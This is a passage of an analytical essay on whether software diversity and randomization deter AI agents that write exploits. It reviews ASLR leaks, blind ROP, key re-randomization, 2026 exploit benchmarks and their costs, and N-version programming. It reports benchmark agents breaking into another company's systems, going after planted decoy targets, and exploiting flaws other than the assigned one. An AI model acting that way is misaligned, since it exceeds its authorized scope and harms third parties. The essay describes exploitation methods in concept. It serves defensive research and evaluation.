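Evans and colleagues list other ways to shorten the search. An attacker who injects code can put a run of do-nothing instructions in front of it, so that a jump to any of them leads to the code. With 127 such instructions, 128 addresses work, which shortens the search by up to 7 bits. In a web browser, a malicious page can fill much of the memory with copies of the attack code, and if this is done well, the attack often succeeds on the first try.

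Some exploits need no secret. Early versions of address randomization left parts of memory at fixed addresses that an attacker could rely on. Other versions shift a whole block of memory by one random amount, so an exploit that overwrites a neighboring item within the block still works. An attack on a web application's database queries does not depend on memory addresses. Evans and colleagues point out that re-randomizing, however often, does nothing against any of these exploits.

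Offline search can therefore reduce the work an attacker must do at the live target. AI can't guess the victim's layout any better than a person can, but it may find an exploit that requires less knowledge of that layout.

### Learning the secret from a leak

The attacker can also get the program to reveal its memory layout, because many programs have flaws that disclose private memory. In an example that Evans and colleagues describe, a standard function copies text but omits the character that marks its end. When the program prints the text, it also prints whatever is stored next, which may include an address. One leaked address can reduce 65,536 possible layouts to one.

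A leak of this kind is an ordinary vulnerability, so the attacker can look for it offline. Once found, it works against every machine that runs the program, even if their layouts differ. In the cost formula, the one-time effort of discovery rises, but the effort at each target falls from thousands of guesses to a request or two. This undoes much of what randomization achieved, because the attacker no longer has to repeat most of the work at every target.

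Snow, Monrose and colleagues (2013) showed in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* that leaks could defeat much finer randomization than PaX's. They considered programs in which every function or instruction sits somewhere different on each machine, so that one address no longer reveals the location of the rest. Their attack used a flaw that let a script read memory repeatedly. Starting from a single leaked address, the script read the victim's code page by page, searched it for usable gadgets and assembled the exploit during the attack. They demonstrated it on Internet Explorer 8. Franz's proposal of a unique binary for every computer assumes that the attacker cannot see which binary the target runs. With this attack, the attacker did not need to know the binary in advance, because the script adapted the exploit to each victim automatically, without any AI.

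*Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) describes an attack on servers that doesn't require a copy of the program. It needs a buffer overflow and a server that restarts after crashes with its memory layout unchanged. The attacker overwrites the stack one byte at a time and watches whether the server crashes, which can reveal secret values piece by piece, and then uses the same signal to find useful code. The paper's tool took over three servers, including the widely used nginx and MySQL, in fewer than 4,000 requests and at most about 20 minutes each. The attack causes many crashes, so it still depends on the defender not reacting.

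Randomization is therefore a barrier only while the layout stays secret. How long that lasts depends on the supply of memory-disclosure flaws and the effort needed to find them. Sadeghi (2017), in *Moving Targets vs. Moving Adversaries*, thought memory-corruption flaws were unlikely to disappear soon, even after almost three decades of work on them. AI search reduces the effort of finding leaks, since looking for a leak is the same sort of task as looking for any other flaw. Attackers now need at least two flaws where one used to be enough, but the extra work is in finding them.

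### Changing faster than the attacker learns

Re-randomizing helps more when the attacker learns the secret gradually. Evans and colleagues analyzed this for instruction-set randomization, a defense that scrambles a program's instructions with a secret key and unscrambles them just before they run, so code injected by an attacker turns into nonsense. A four-byte key has about 4.3 billion possible values, but researchers had found a way to test parts of the key separately. An attacker who can confirm one byte at a time needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes, and 514 on average.

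If the defender changes the key before the attacker has all four bytes, the attacker must start again. The chance of finding all four within m probes (for m up to 256) is the number of ways to choose 4 things from m, divided by 256⁴. The table shows this chance for several values of m, with times that assume 20 milliseconds per probe. *Moving Target Defenses in the Helix Self-Regenerative Architecture* (Le Goues, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2013) gives that figure as the average for the original attack.

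| Key changes after | Chance of success per key | Average probes needed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 514 | 10 seconds |
| 100 probes | 1 in 1,100 | 110,000 | 37 minutes |
| 50 probes | 1 in 19,000 | 930,000 | 5 hours |
| 25 probes | 1 in 340,000 | 8.5 million | 2 days |
| 5 probes | 1 in 860 million | 4.3 billion | 2.7 years |
| 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 17 billion | 11 years |

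Changing the key every 100 probes gains the defender about half an hour, while changing it every 5 probes gains years. A defender who changes the key slightly too slowly therefore gains very little. Le Goues and colleagues built a system that changed the key every 100 milliseconds, which allows about five probes. The system slowed programs down by 14% on average, and nearly all of the slowdown came from the software layer that did the unscrambling rather than from changing the keys.

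Le Goues and colleagues noted, however, that an attacker with many machines can send probes in parallel. If ten machines probe at once and all the server's processes share a key, the attacker can try ten times as many values for each byte before the key changes. The attacker needs all four bytes from the same key, so the chance of success rises by a factor of 10⁴, and the time needed for the attack falls from 2.7 years to about two and a half hours.

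When one reply reveals the whole secret, the defender has even less time. Evans and colleagues observed that attackers can build the final exploit automatically from the leaked information, so the defender has only the two network round trips between the leak and the attack. An AI agent may take hours to design an attack, but it can do this offline and then send a script that runs at network speed, so the agent's thinking time doesn't help the defender.

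Defenders can change the key in response to events, such as after every crash, instead of on a timer. Evans and colleagues warn that an attacker may then find a probe that doesn't trigger the change. They think it is more promising to combine defenses so that the attacker must guess two secrets correctly at once. For example, an attacker who can test an instruction key one byte at a time faces 8 bits of uncertainty per test, or 32 if each test also requires a correct guess of a 24-bit address. The combination fails if the attacker can test the two secrets separately, or if the exploit reuses existing code and never needs the instruction key.

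How quickly a system must change depends on what the attacker has to learn. A web server may need to change within milliseconds. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) cites an analysis suggesting that hourly changes may be enough for an electricity grid. An attacker on the grid falsifies sensor readings, which must fit the physics of the network to pass the operator's error checks. The defender adjusts the electrical properties of some power lines so that false readings made for the old network no longer fit. The attacker must then work out the new properties from measurements, which takes time.

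### Trials of moving targets in 2026

Two papers from 2026 test moving-target schemes against attackers who adapt or follow patterns, though neither describes an AI agent as the attacker. Xiao and Weng start from a weakness in existing methods for choosing a grid operator's adjustments. These methods compute the single best plan for the current conditions, so similar conditions produce similar plans, and an attacker who watches for long enough can learn them. If a system changes every hour but keeps returning to the same few states, its N is much smaller than it seems.

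They trained a generative model to propose many different plans that are all nearly as good. In simulations of standard test grids with 118 and 300 nodes, the plans were about as feasible as those from the older methods, scored higher on a measure that combines detection of false readings with operating cost, and took about a tenth of the computing time to produce. The detection part of that score assumes an attacker who still uses the old model of the grid, so it measures how badly outdated knowledge fails, not how quickly a capable attacker would update it.

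Li (2026) tests a scheme that keeps changing computers' network addresses so that an intruder who scans for them finds less. The test network had 8 computers and 256 addresses. The paper's title, *LLM*, stands for "LSTM Look-ahead Moving Target Defense". An LSTM is an older kind of neural network, and the scheme involves no large language model.

Purely random shuffling gives weak protection on a network this small. An intruder who tries addresses at random finds a first computer after about 29 attempts if the addresses are fixed, and after 32 if they change after every attempt. Finding all eight takes about 228 attempts with fixed addresses and 696 with changing ones, which is three times as many but still very few. To improve on random shuffling, Li's scheme tries to predict which addresses the intruder will scan next and moves computers away from them. It combines the predictions of three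 neural networks by vote, each trained on one scanning pattern.

Li reports that this beat the baseline shuffling method on both security and overhead. The attacks were scans simulated with the scanning tool Nmap and a program that imitated typical patterns. The neural networks had learned from the same kinds of patterns, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who notices the predictions and scans differently. In Li's scenario, the intruder already controls a computer on the network. Legitimate computers find each other by looking up a name and receiving the current address, and an intruder on one of them could presumably do the same instead of scanning.

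### AI agents against active defenders

Three other tests from 2026 used real AI attackers. None was a trial of address randomization or address shuffling, but they provide some evidence about whether an agent can cope with other difficulties at a live target, such as failed attempts and detection.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on a simulated company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. The network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so d, in the terms used above, was zero. AISI therefore wrote that it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

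*ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested an AI attacker that had already broken into a Windows server against an AI defender that read the server's logs. The two took turns, and a third AI judged whether the defender had made a convincing case. All three used Claude Opus 4.7. With noisy logs and no detection rules, the attacker reached its goal in 94 of 100 runs. With clean logs and four detection rules, it succeeded in 77. When the defender also had information about the attacker's methods, it succeeded in 52.

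Aurora, an older system that plans a whole attack in advance and cannot change it when the defender reacts, was run through the same trials. Its successes fell from 84 to 20 to 0. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, can adapt but lacked the special planning structure, and its successes fell from 94 to 63 to 37. Detection stopped Aurora completely but only reduced the successes of the attackers that could adapt.

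The game's rules made it fairly easy for the attacker to change course. When the defender detected an action, the attacker lost that round's results and could not use the action again, but stayed on the server. The judge also told the attacker what had given it away. A real defender might have disconnected the server at the first detection, and would not have explained why. The success rates therefore probably overstate how well the attacker would do against such a defender.

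*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) let the defender act as well as watch. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, and CYBER RANGES supplied some of the test networks. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. With no defender, it captured all 6 of the hidden files that marked success on a network of 6 machines, and 20 of 30 on a network of 30 machines. Against an AI defender with administrator access to every machine, it captured none on either network. That defender cost $2.81 to run on the small network and $1.31 on the large one.

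The defenders achieved part of this success on the large network by setting the firewalls to refuse all traffic by default. This made every server unreachable to attackers, and presumably to customers too.

A defender on a single machine achieved much less. On the small network, it secured one of two web servers within five minutes, but the attacker got in through the other, which had the same vulnerability. The large network had ten such servers, so defending one left nine open to the same exploit. Because the servers were a monoculture, securing one of them barely hindered the attacker.

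Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two more realistic networks, with roughly 15 and 20 machines, that CYBER RANGES had built for professional exercises. The defender had administrator passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start. On the smaller network, which imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency, the unopposed attacker took over 16 machines in about 48 hours, spread over several sessions. Against a defender, it took over none in just under 7 hours. The defender noticed the attack within 32 minutes and blocked it within 48 minutes. It is hard to tell how much the defender contributed, because this session was much shorter than the unopposed campaign. A smaller AI model defending the network also kept the attacker out despite putting its firewall rules in the wrong places, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

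The other network imitated a technology company. Without a defender, the attacker took over 11 machines in about 4 hours. It used only default and reused passwords and exploited no software vulnerabilities, so no form of software diversity would have hindered it. With a defender present, the attacker needed about 12 hours to take over 6 machines, which still gave it control of the company's central user accounts.

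How the attacker got there matters for defenses that rely on changing secrets. The defender had replaced all the passwords for those accounts, which is a form of re-randomization. It had also detected 6,192 password guesses and blocked the address they came from. But it had left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found the defender's password-changing commands in the logs, and read the new administrator password from them.

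## Controlled tests of AI agents writing exploits against hardened programs

Whether extra variants deter an attacker depends heavily on the adaptation cost a, but no published test appears to measure it directly for AI agents. In several 2026 tests that come close, researchers gave an agent a program with a flaw and recorded whether it could build a working exploit. Some also turned mitigations on and off, and some recorded what each attempt cost. The results give rough values for part of the discovery cost D, some information about the carry-over s, and a basis for a first guess at a.

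### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 known vulnerabilities, all since repaired: 520 in ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel. Academic researchers designed the benchmark. Co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google arranged access to their companies' models and helped run some of the tests.

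The agent started with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had two hours to turn that input into an exploit and use it against a separate copy of the program. To prove success, it had to submit a secret value that only unauthorized code could read. An AI judge then checked that the agent had used the assigned flaw.

With mitigations off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, managed 54, and none of the other four models managed more than 15. Wang and colleagues then re-ran the successful tasks with mitigations on:

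| Target | Mythos Preview, off | Mythos Preview, on | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 browser engine | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The mitigations stopped Mythos Preview from exploiting 71% of the flaws it had exploited without them, and stopped GPT-5.5 from exploiting about 83% of those it had exploited. GPT-5.4 went from exploiting 54 flaws to 3, and the other four models exploited none.

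The agents that got past the mitigations mostly used the same shortcuts as human attackers. Some built exploits that needed only part of a secret address and guessed the rest. Others found a leak or relied on known weaknesses in the mitigation. Wang and colleagues do not report any agent breaking a mitigation in a new and general way.

### How much of the drop is due to diversity

Wang and colleagues turned on several mitigations at once, and only some of them make one machine differ from another. In V8, they turned on address randomization and a sandbox that keeps a corrupted object from reaching the rest of the program's memory. In the kernel, they turned on KASLR and blocked a feature that exposes more of the kernel to unprivileged programs. The sandbox and the blocked feature are the same on every machine, so they would protect a monoculture equally well. Nobody can tell from the totals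 how much of the drop in V8 and the kernel came from randomization.

The figures for ordinary programs are easier to interpret because both mitigations used there depend on secrets that differ from one run to the next. One was address randomization. The other was stack canaries, which are random values stored next to return addresses so that the program can detect when something has overwritten them. The fall from 107 to 25 is therefore the study's best estimate of how much random secrets hinder a capable agent.

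Even that figure may partly reflect chance. An agent that succeeds once at a task may fail the next time, and Wang and colleagues did not report a second run with the mitigations still off. In a similar test on V8, described below, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three attempts at a flaw it could exploit. If it was equally reliable on the 157 tasks, repeating them with the mitigations off would have produced about 105 successes, and the mitigations would account only for the drop from 105 to 45.

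Other features of the design lead it to undercount exploits. Wang and colleagues re-ran only the earlier successes, so they could not count any flaw that an agent missed the first time but might have exploited on a second attempt, with or without mitigations. The two-hour limit also excludes slower exploits. In a separate run with mitigations off and six hours per task, Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes. For a model like Mythos Preview, some of the failures may therefore be exploits that needed more than two hours.

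The results also leave out the live cost m almost entirely. The agent could attack the target as often as it liked within the time limit and ask for a clean copy whenever it damaged the old one, and nobody was watching for crashes. An exploit that guesses part of an address works well under these conditions.

The count of 157 also understates what Mythos Preview could do, because an attacker can use any flaw that works. Mythos Preview obtained the secret value in 226 tasks, 69 of them through a flaw other than the assigned one. GPT-5.5 obtained it in 210 tasks, 90 of them through a different flaw. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In a few cases it judged the assigned flaw unusable and searched for another. Since artificial variants share their flaws, an attacker who finds one flaw hard to exploit on a particular variant can try another.

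Wang and colleagues offer some support for the idea that exploits transfer badly. They write that kernel exploits are hard partly because changing the kernel's version or settings can alter its behavior so much that each build needs its own approach. This is an observation about the field, and they did not test one exploit on several builds.

### ExploitBench and its three random layouts

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested whether exploits survive a change of memory layout. They used 41 known flaws in V8 and left its normal defenses on, including the sandbox and address randomization. The agent received the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw. It had 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action, and made three separate attempts at every flaw.

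An automatic grader scored 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. For the more advanced capabilities, the grader ran the exploit three times, each time rearranging the objects in memory and changing the secret values the exploit had to find. One of these counted only if the exploit demonstrated it in all three runs.

Agents submitted 429 exploits that contained a fixed address, either leaked in an earlier run or guessed, and none earned credit. These failures illustrate the first premise of the cost argument, as did the lpr demonstration of 1997.

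But Mythos Preview still ran its own code in 18 of the 41 cases. Those exploits passed all three rounds without modification, because an exploit can work out the current layout while it runs. In the cost formula, the carry-over s between random layouts of the same V8 build was close to 1 for these exploits, so the adaptation term (1 − s)na is close to zero. As with the memory leaks described earlier, the attacker does the work of defeating randomization only once, as part of D.

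The grader gave credit only to exploits that worked on every layout it tried, so these 18 cases show what an attacker can achieve, not how a typical exploit behaves. The results also depend on the kind of program. A browser runs scripts from strangers, which gives an attacker a way to read memory and do calculations inside the target. Snow and colleagues used scripts this way in 2013 to adapt an exploit to each victim automatically. A server that accepts only short requests gives an attacker much less opportunity to do this, so the attacker may have to guess instead.

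None of the eight publicly available models ran its own code in the main test. GPT-5.5 did so for one flaw when Lee and Brumley let it use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the results, adds that Mythos Preview reached 21 flaws across its main attempts and a second set combined. In the second set, the test software reminded it to use its remaining turns or finish up. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, and Lee and Brumley checked the records.

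One of these exploits, written by Mythos Preview, bears on the live cost because it worked nearly every time, while the published exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. Cheng and colleagues point out that reliability is valuable because an attacker may get only one attempt at a real target. An attacker can thus use cheap computing on their own machines to reduce failures at the target, and m may fall along with D even if nobody makes the target easier to probe.

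Lee and Brumley did not test exploits against a build that the attacker cannot identify, which they mention as a separate reliability problem. Their three rounds rearranged the memory of a single build, whereas a diversifying compiler also changes the machine code. An exploit that still works after memory is rearranged may or may not work when the machine code changes too.

### One flaw in six settings

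The experiment that comes closest to measuring adaptation cost used a much smaller program. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026) describes giving agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a compact JavaScript interpreter. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One of Heelan's own AI agents had found the flaw, so there was no published exploit that could have been in the models' training data.

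Heelan set up six scenarios around this one flaw, varying the mitigations, the attack's goal and what the exploit could assume. In some, the agent did not know how memory would be arranged when the attack began, or could not write fixed distances into the exploit. The goals included opening a command shell and writing a file. The agents produced over 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

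Most solutions took less than an hour. Heelan capped each run at 30 million tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, and a run that used them all cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a file even though several strong mitigations were on and Heelan had removed the interpreter's own file functions. GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens and just over three hours, and cost about $50. Because Heelan was running four agents in parallel, he put the true cost nearer $150.

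These prices approximate the cost of adapting an exploit to another variant, because the flaw stayed the same while its surroundings changed. Adapting one to a shuffled copy of QuickJS would probably cost less than $30, though, for two reasons. Heelan reports the price of whole runs, and an attacker who already had a working exploit for one setting would presumably pay less to modify it. The changes between his scenarios were also larger than those a diversifying compiler makes, since a new mitigation can force the attacker to find a different method, while an exploit for a shuffled program may need only new addresses.

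Heelan's first caveat is that QuickJS has at most about a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and nobody could be sure how agents would do on those without trying. His second is that the exploits used known gaps in how real systems apply mitigations, as human attackers do, rather than defeating any mitigation in general. That is somewhat reassuring for designers of mitigations, but it doesn't help the cost argument much, because an attacker has to learn about a gap only once if it exists wherever the mitigation is installed.

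Heelan's figures can still be applied to the earlier example of a million machines worth $10 each. If live cost is negligible, the defender needs more than 333,000 variants to deter the attacker when an adaptation costs $30, and about 67,000 when it costs $150. A few thousand variants would not be enough at either price, but a unique binary for every machine would be, because the attacker would spend at least $30 to gain $10. On these numbers, as exploits become cheaper to write, coarse diversity stops deterring attackers before very fine diversity does. At the prices for compromised machines that Herley cited, an attacker would profit from a variant with 1,000 machines if adapting cost $30, but would only roughly break even at $150.

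### Searches that a mistake can end

Heelan used the results to ask which parts of an attack will soon depend on computing budgets rather than on the number of skilled people. He said that an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help and must have a quick, accurate way to check whether it has found one. Exploit writing meets both requirements. An agent can check an exploit for QuickJS, for example, by seeing whether it opens a network connection, which QuickJS normally cannot do.

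Third, Heelan distinguished offline search from the rest of an attack. An agent working on its own copy of the target can fail thousands of times before using a result, but on someone else's network one wrong action may get it discovered and removed, ending the search and perhaps the whole operation. He put getting in with an exploit, moving between machines, keeping access and stealing data in this second group, because some of the search for a solution has to happen on the real network, where using more tokens does not recover a lost position.

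His experiments provided less information about such tasks, though he did not think they were beyond AI. As an indicator, he suggested watching for companies that sell agents able to take over running large production systems, because those agents face the same difficulty. An agent that deletes the main database, for example, cannot try again. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had automated this work completely.

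This division is nearly the same as that between adaptation cost and live cost, and it is why the benchmark results need careful interpretation. Agents in ExploitGym could reset the target, and agents in ExploitBench could submit exploits to the grader without limit, so no mistake ended the search in either test. The scores therefore measure the part of an attack that Heelan expected to become cheap first.

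### Scores of later models

The models in these tests were no longer the strongest by the autumn of 2026. In June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many tokens. It found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit in Chromium and Firefox, but did not assemble a complete attack on either browser under the conditions OpenAI tested.

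The scores rose again in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the following results, with production safeguards switched off for OpenAI's own models:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

For comparison, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17.5%, in the original ExploitGym test. The increase is probably real, but the figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI removed the time limit for its own two models, although it thought this made little difference, and it did not state which mitigations were on. The perfect score on ExploitBench combines the capabilities a model showed in five attempts at each flaw, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account by the security company Socket. That is a different measure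 from the 18 of 41 flaws on which Mythos Preview ran its own code.

The flaws in both benchmarks are also public, so a newer model may have read about them in training. ExploitBench's changing layouts prevent a model from reusing a memorized address, but not a memorized method. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites this concern as the reason for building a second V8 test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. On that test, Astra scored 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when the limit on turns interfered less. Familiarity with the older flaws may explain part of the gap between 100% and 39%, but the stricter goal of running code in V8 and official Chrome releases may also contribute. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow that.

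During this second test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, suggests a similar jump in ability. It reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company worked with OpenAI on the tests.

ExploitGym scores may also be misleading because an agent may look for the secret value outside the assigned program. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while running this benchmark. OpenAI then planted decoy targets around the hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of the trials and Astra in none.

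### What an AI-written exploit costs

The average cost of a single attempt understates the cost of an exploit, because the attacker also pays for failed attempts. The last column of this table shows the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of flaws the model exploited.

| Test | Model | Average cost of an attempt | Cost per exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, mitigations off | GPT-5.5 | $34.55 | about $260 |
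| Wang and colleagues, mitigations off | GPT-5.4 | $25.43 | about $420 |
| Wang and colleagues, mitigations off | Claude Opus 4.6 | $21.76 | about $1,300 |
| Lee and Brumley, defenses on | Mythos Preview | $203.93 | about $1,400 |
| Lee and Brumley, defenses on | GPT-5.5 with Codex | $10 | about $1,230 |

The last row shows how far the two measures can differ. GPT-5.5 with Codex produced a complete exploit in one of 123 runs, and that run cost $17.80. Weaker models often cost more per complete exploit, even though each attempt costs less.

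Wang and colleagues don't report the cost of the runs with mitigations on. If each cost as much as an average run, GPT-5.5's 120 repeat attempts came to about $4,100. Adding this to the $31,000 for the first round and dividing by the 21 remaining successes gives roughly $1,700 per exploit, about six and a half times the price without mitigations. That is still low by the standards of people who buy exploits. Google, for example, offered $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw in ExploitBench.

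A test outside a benchmark cost somewhat more. Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit* describes an attack on the chat program Discord, which contained a copy of Chrome nine major versions out of date. The AI charges came to $2,283, and a person spent about 20 hours helping the model when it got stuck. At an assumed $100 an hour, that help would add about $2,000. In this case the model reduced the skilled labor needed but did not eliminate it.

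All these figures leave out the cost of finding the flaw, because the agents knew about it in advance. The researchers also had access that most attackers lack. Mythos Preview was not on public sale at the time of the tests, and Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 through a program that removes its safety filters for approved researchers. When they turned the filters back on, the system blocked 88.2% of the attempts before the agent acted, and the rest made no progress toward an exploit. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

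### The price of the hundredth variant

None of these tests followed an attacker from one variant of a program to the next. ExploitGym changed the mitigations but started each task from scratch, and ExploitBench changed the layout of a single build. Heelan tested one flaw in different scenarios but didn't report how much work a finished exploit saved on the next one. OpenAI's newer V8 test covers 13 Chrome releases, but the reported score is for 20 different flaws rather than one flaw across all 13 releases.

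Even knowing the cost of adapting an exploit to the second variant would not be enough to estimate the total, because the cost may fall with practice. Suppose each of the 999 adaptations in the mail-program example costs $30, for a total of about $30,000. If the agent instead learns enough from the first ten to write a script that handles every later variant for 10 cents, the total is about $400. The second variant costs $30 in both cases, so measuring it alone would not show which total to expect. Coffman and Gearhart expected the cost to fall roughly as in the second case.

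An experiment to settle this would be simple to set up. Researchers could use a diversifying compiler to make a hundred variants of one program with one known flaw. An agent would exploit the first variant and then receive the others one at a time, keeping its earlier exploits and notes. The researchers would record the cost of each success and test every exploit on all hundred variants to measure s. In one comparison group, the agent would start each variant without its notes, to show how much of the savings comes from experience. In another, it would get the same variant repeatedly, to show how much costs vary by chance.

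The agent should also be allowed to look for one exploit that works on all the variants, since a real attacker would. Coffman and Gearhart found that some gadgets survive in whole groups of variants, which suggests that such an exploit may be possible when the compiler makes only small changes. Repeating the experiment with stronger forms of diversity would show how much change a defender needs before the agent has to do substantial work on each variant.

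The price should not be an obstacle. At Heelan's $30 a run, one run against each of a hundred QuickJS variants would cost about $3,000. A hundred runs on V8 at Mythos Preview's average price would cost about $20,000, less than the $31,000 spent on GPT-5.5's attempts at the full ExploitGym benchmark.

A version of the same experiment could also measure the difficulty of attacking a live target. The agent would practice on some of the variants, then attack one it had never seen and had no copy of, on a machine that permanently blocks it after a fixed number of crashes. Varying that number from one to several thousand would show how much an agent's success depends on being allowed to fail.

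## Experiments on whether separately made versions share flaws

Design diversity makes the attacker pay the discovery cost D again only if the second program lacks the flaw found in the first. Let q be the chance that a flaw found in one version also exists in the other. Excluding adaptation and live costs, two versions cost the attacker about D + (1 − q)D. The second version doubles the attacker's cost if q is 0, and adds nothing if q is 1 and both versions fail on the same input.

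Engineers who build fault-tolerant systems have studied something close to q since the 1980s, although they were worried about accidents rather than attacks.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming can be highly reliable if separately written programs fail independently. If two such programs each fail on one input in 1,000, both fail on only one input in a million. Hardware engineers can often assume that parts fail roughly independently, because parts wear out at different times. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this assumption does not carry over directly to software, whose failures come from design mistakes.

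*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written programs share flaws. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program, part of a simple anti-missile system, read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the 241 outputs each produced for each input with those of a 28th, heavily tested program.

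Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed. A blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), puts the number of shared failures expected if the programs failed independently at about 127. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

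In their table of joint failures, version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14, both from Irvine, failed on all of them. An attacker who found one of those inputs could have used it against all three programs. An input that broke version 12 was less likely to work against version 7, which failed on only 71 of version 12's 427 failing inputs. Of the 90 pairs that combine a failing program from each university, 36 shared at least one failing input. Some of those pairs shared only one or two, perhaps by coincidence, but a single shared input is enough to attack both programs.

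That 40% share is more relevant to security than the comparison with independence. In ordinary use, inputs arrive more or less at random, so reliability depends on how many failing inputs two programs share. An attacker can choose the input, so security depends on whether any shared failing input exists and how hard it is to find. A million random tests could easily miss an input that a deliberate search would find.

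### Hard inputs and shared mistakes

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. The students gave "surprisingly similar" answers when asked which parts had caused the most difficulty. Of the 45 faults found in the programs, about half appeared in two or more programs. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not attribute the shared faults to the specification, which earlier researchers had already used and helped to debug. They also considered that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave common ones.

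Programs that share a mistake can fail on different inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, so rounding gave wrong answers in borderline cases. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one program fail. An attacker who had found this mistake in one program would know what to look for in the next, but would usually need a new input. The cost of attacking the second program would then be closer to the adaptation cost a than to D.

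Eckhardt and Lee had put the idea of hard inputs into a formula in 1985, according to Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

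E(θ²) = E(θ)² + Var(θ)

If versions failed independently, the formula would have only its first term. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 10% of programmers mishandle each input in a hard 1%, and every programmer handles the rest correctly. A version then fails on 0.1% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. The formula gives one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many, even if the programmers never copy from each other.

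Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to two groups of authors, A and B, who work in different ways. The variance becomes a covariance:

E(θ_A θ_B) = E(θ_A)E(θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If the inputs that are hard for group A are easy for group B, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together even less often than if they failed independently. A defender should therefore look for authors who find different inputs difficult.

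Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version systems could still be useful, though less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Supporters of the method still criticized the experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticisms misdescribed their work. A reasonable concern is that most of the participants were students with less than a year of outside programming experience. Almeida and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Cai and others in which better training and a more stable specification greatly reduced the number of joint failures.

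Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately made versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems require.

### Language models as separate authors

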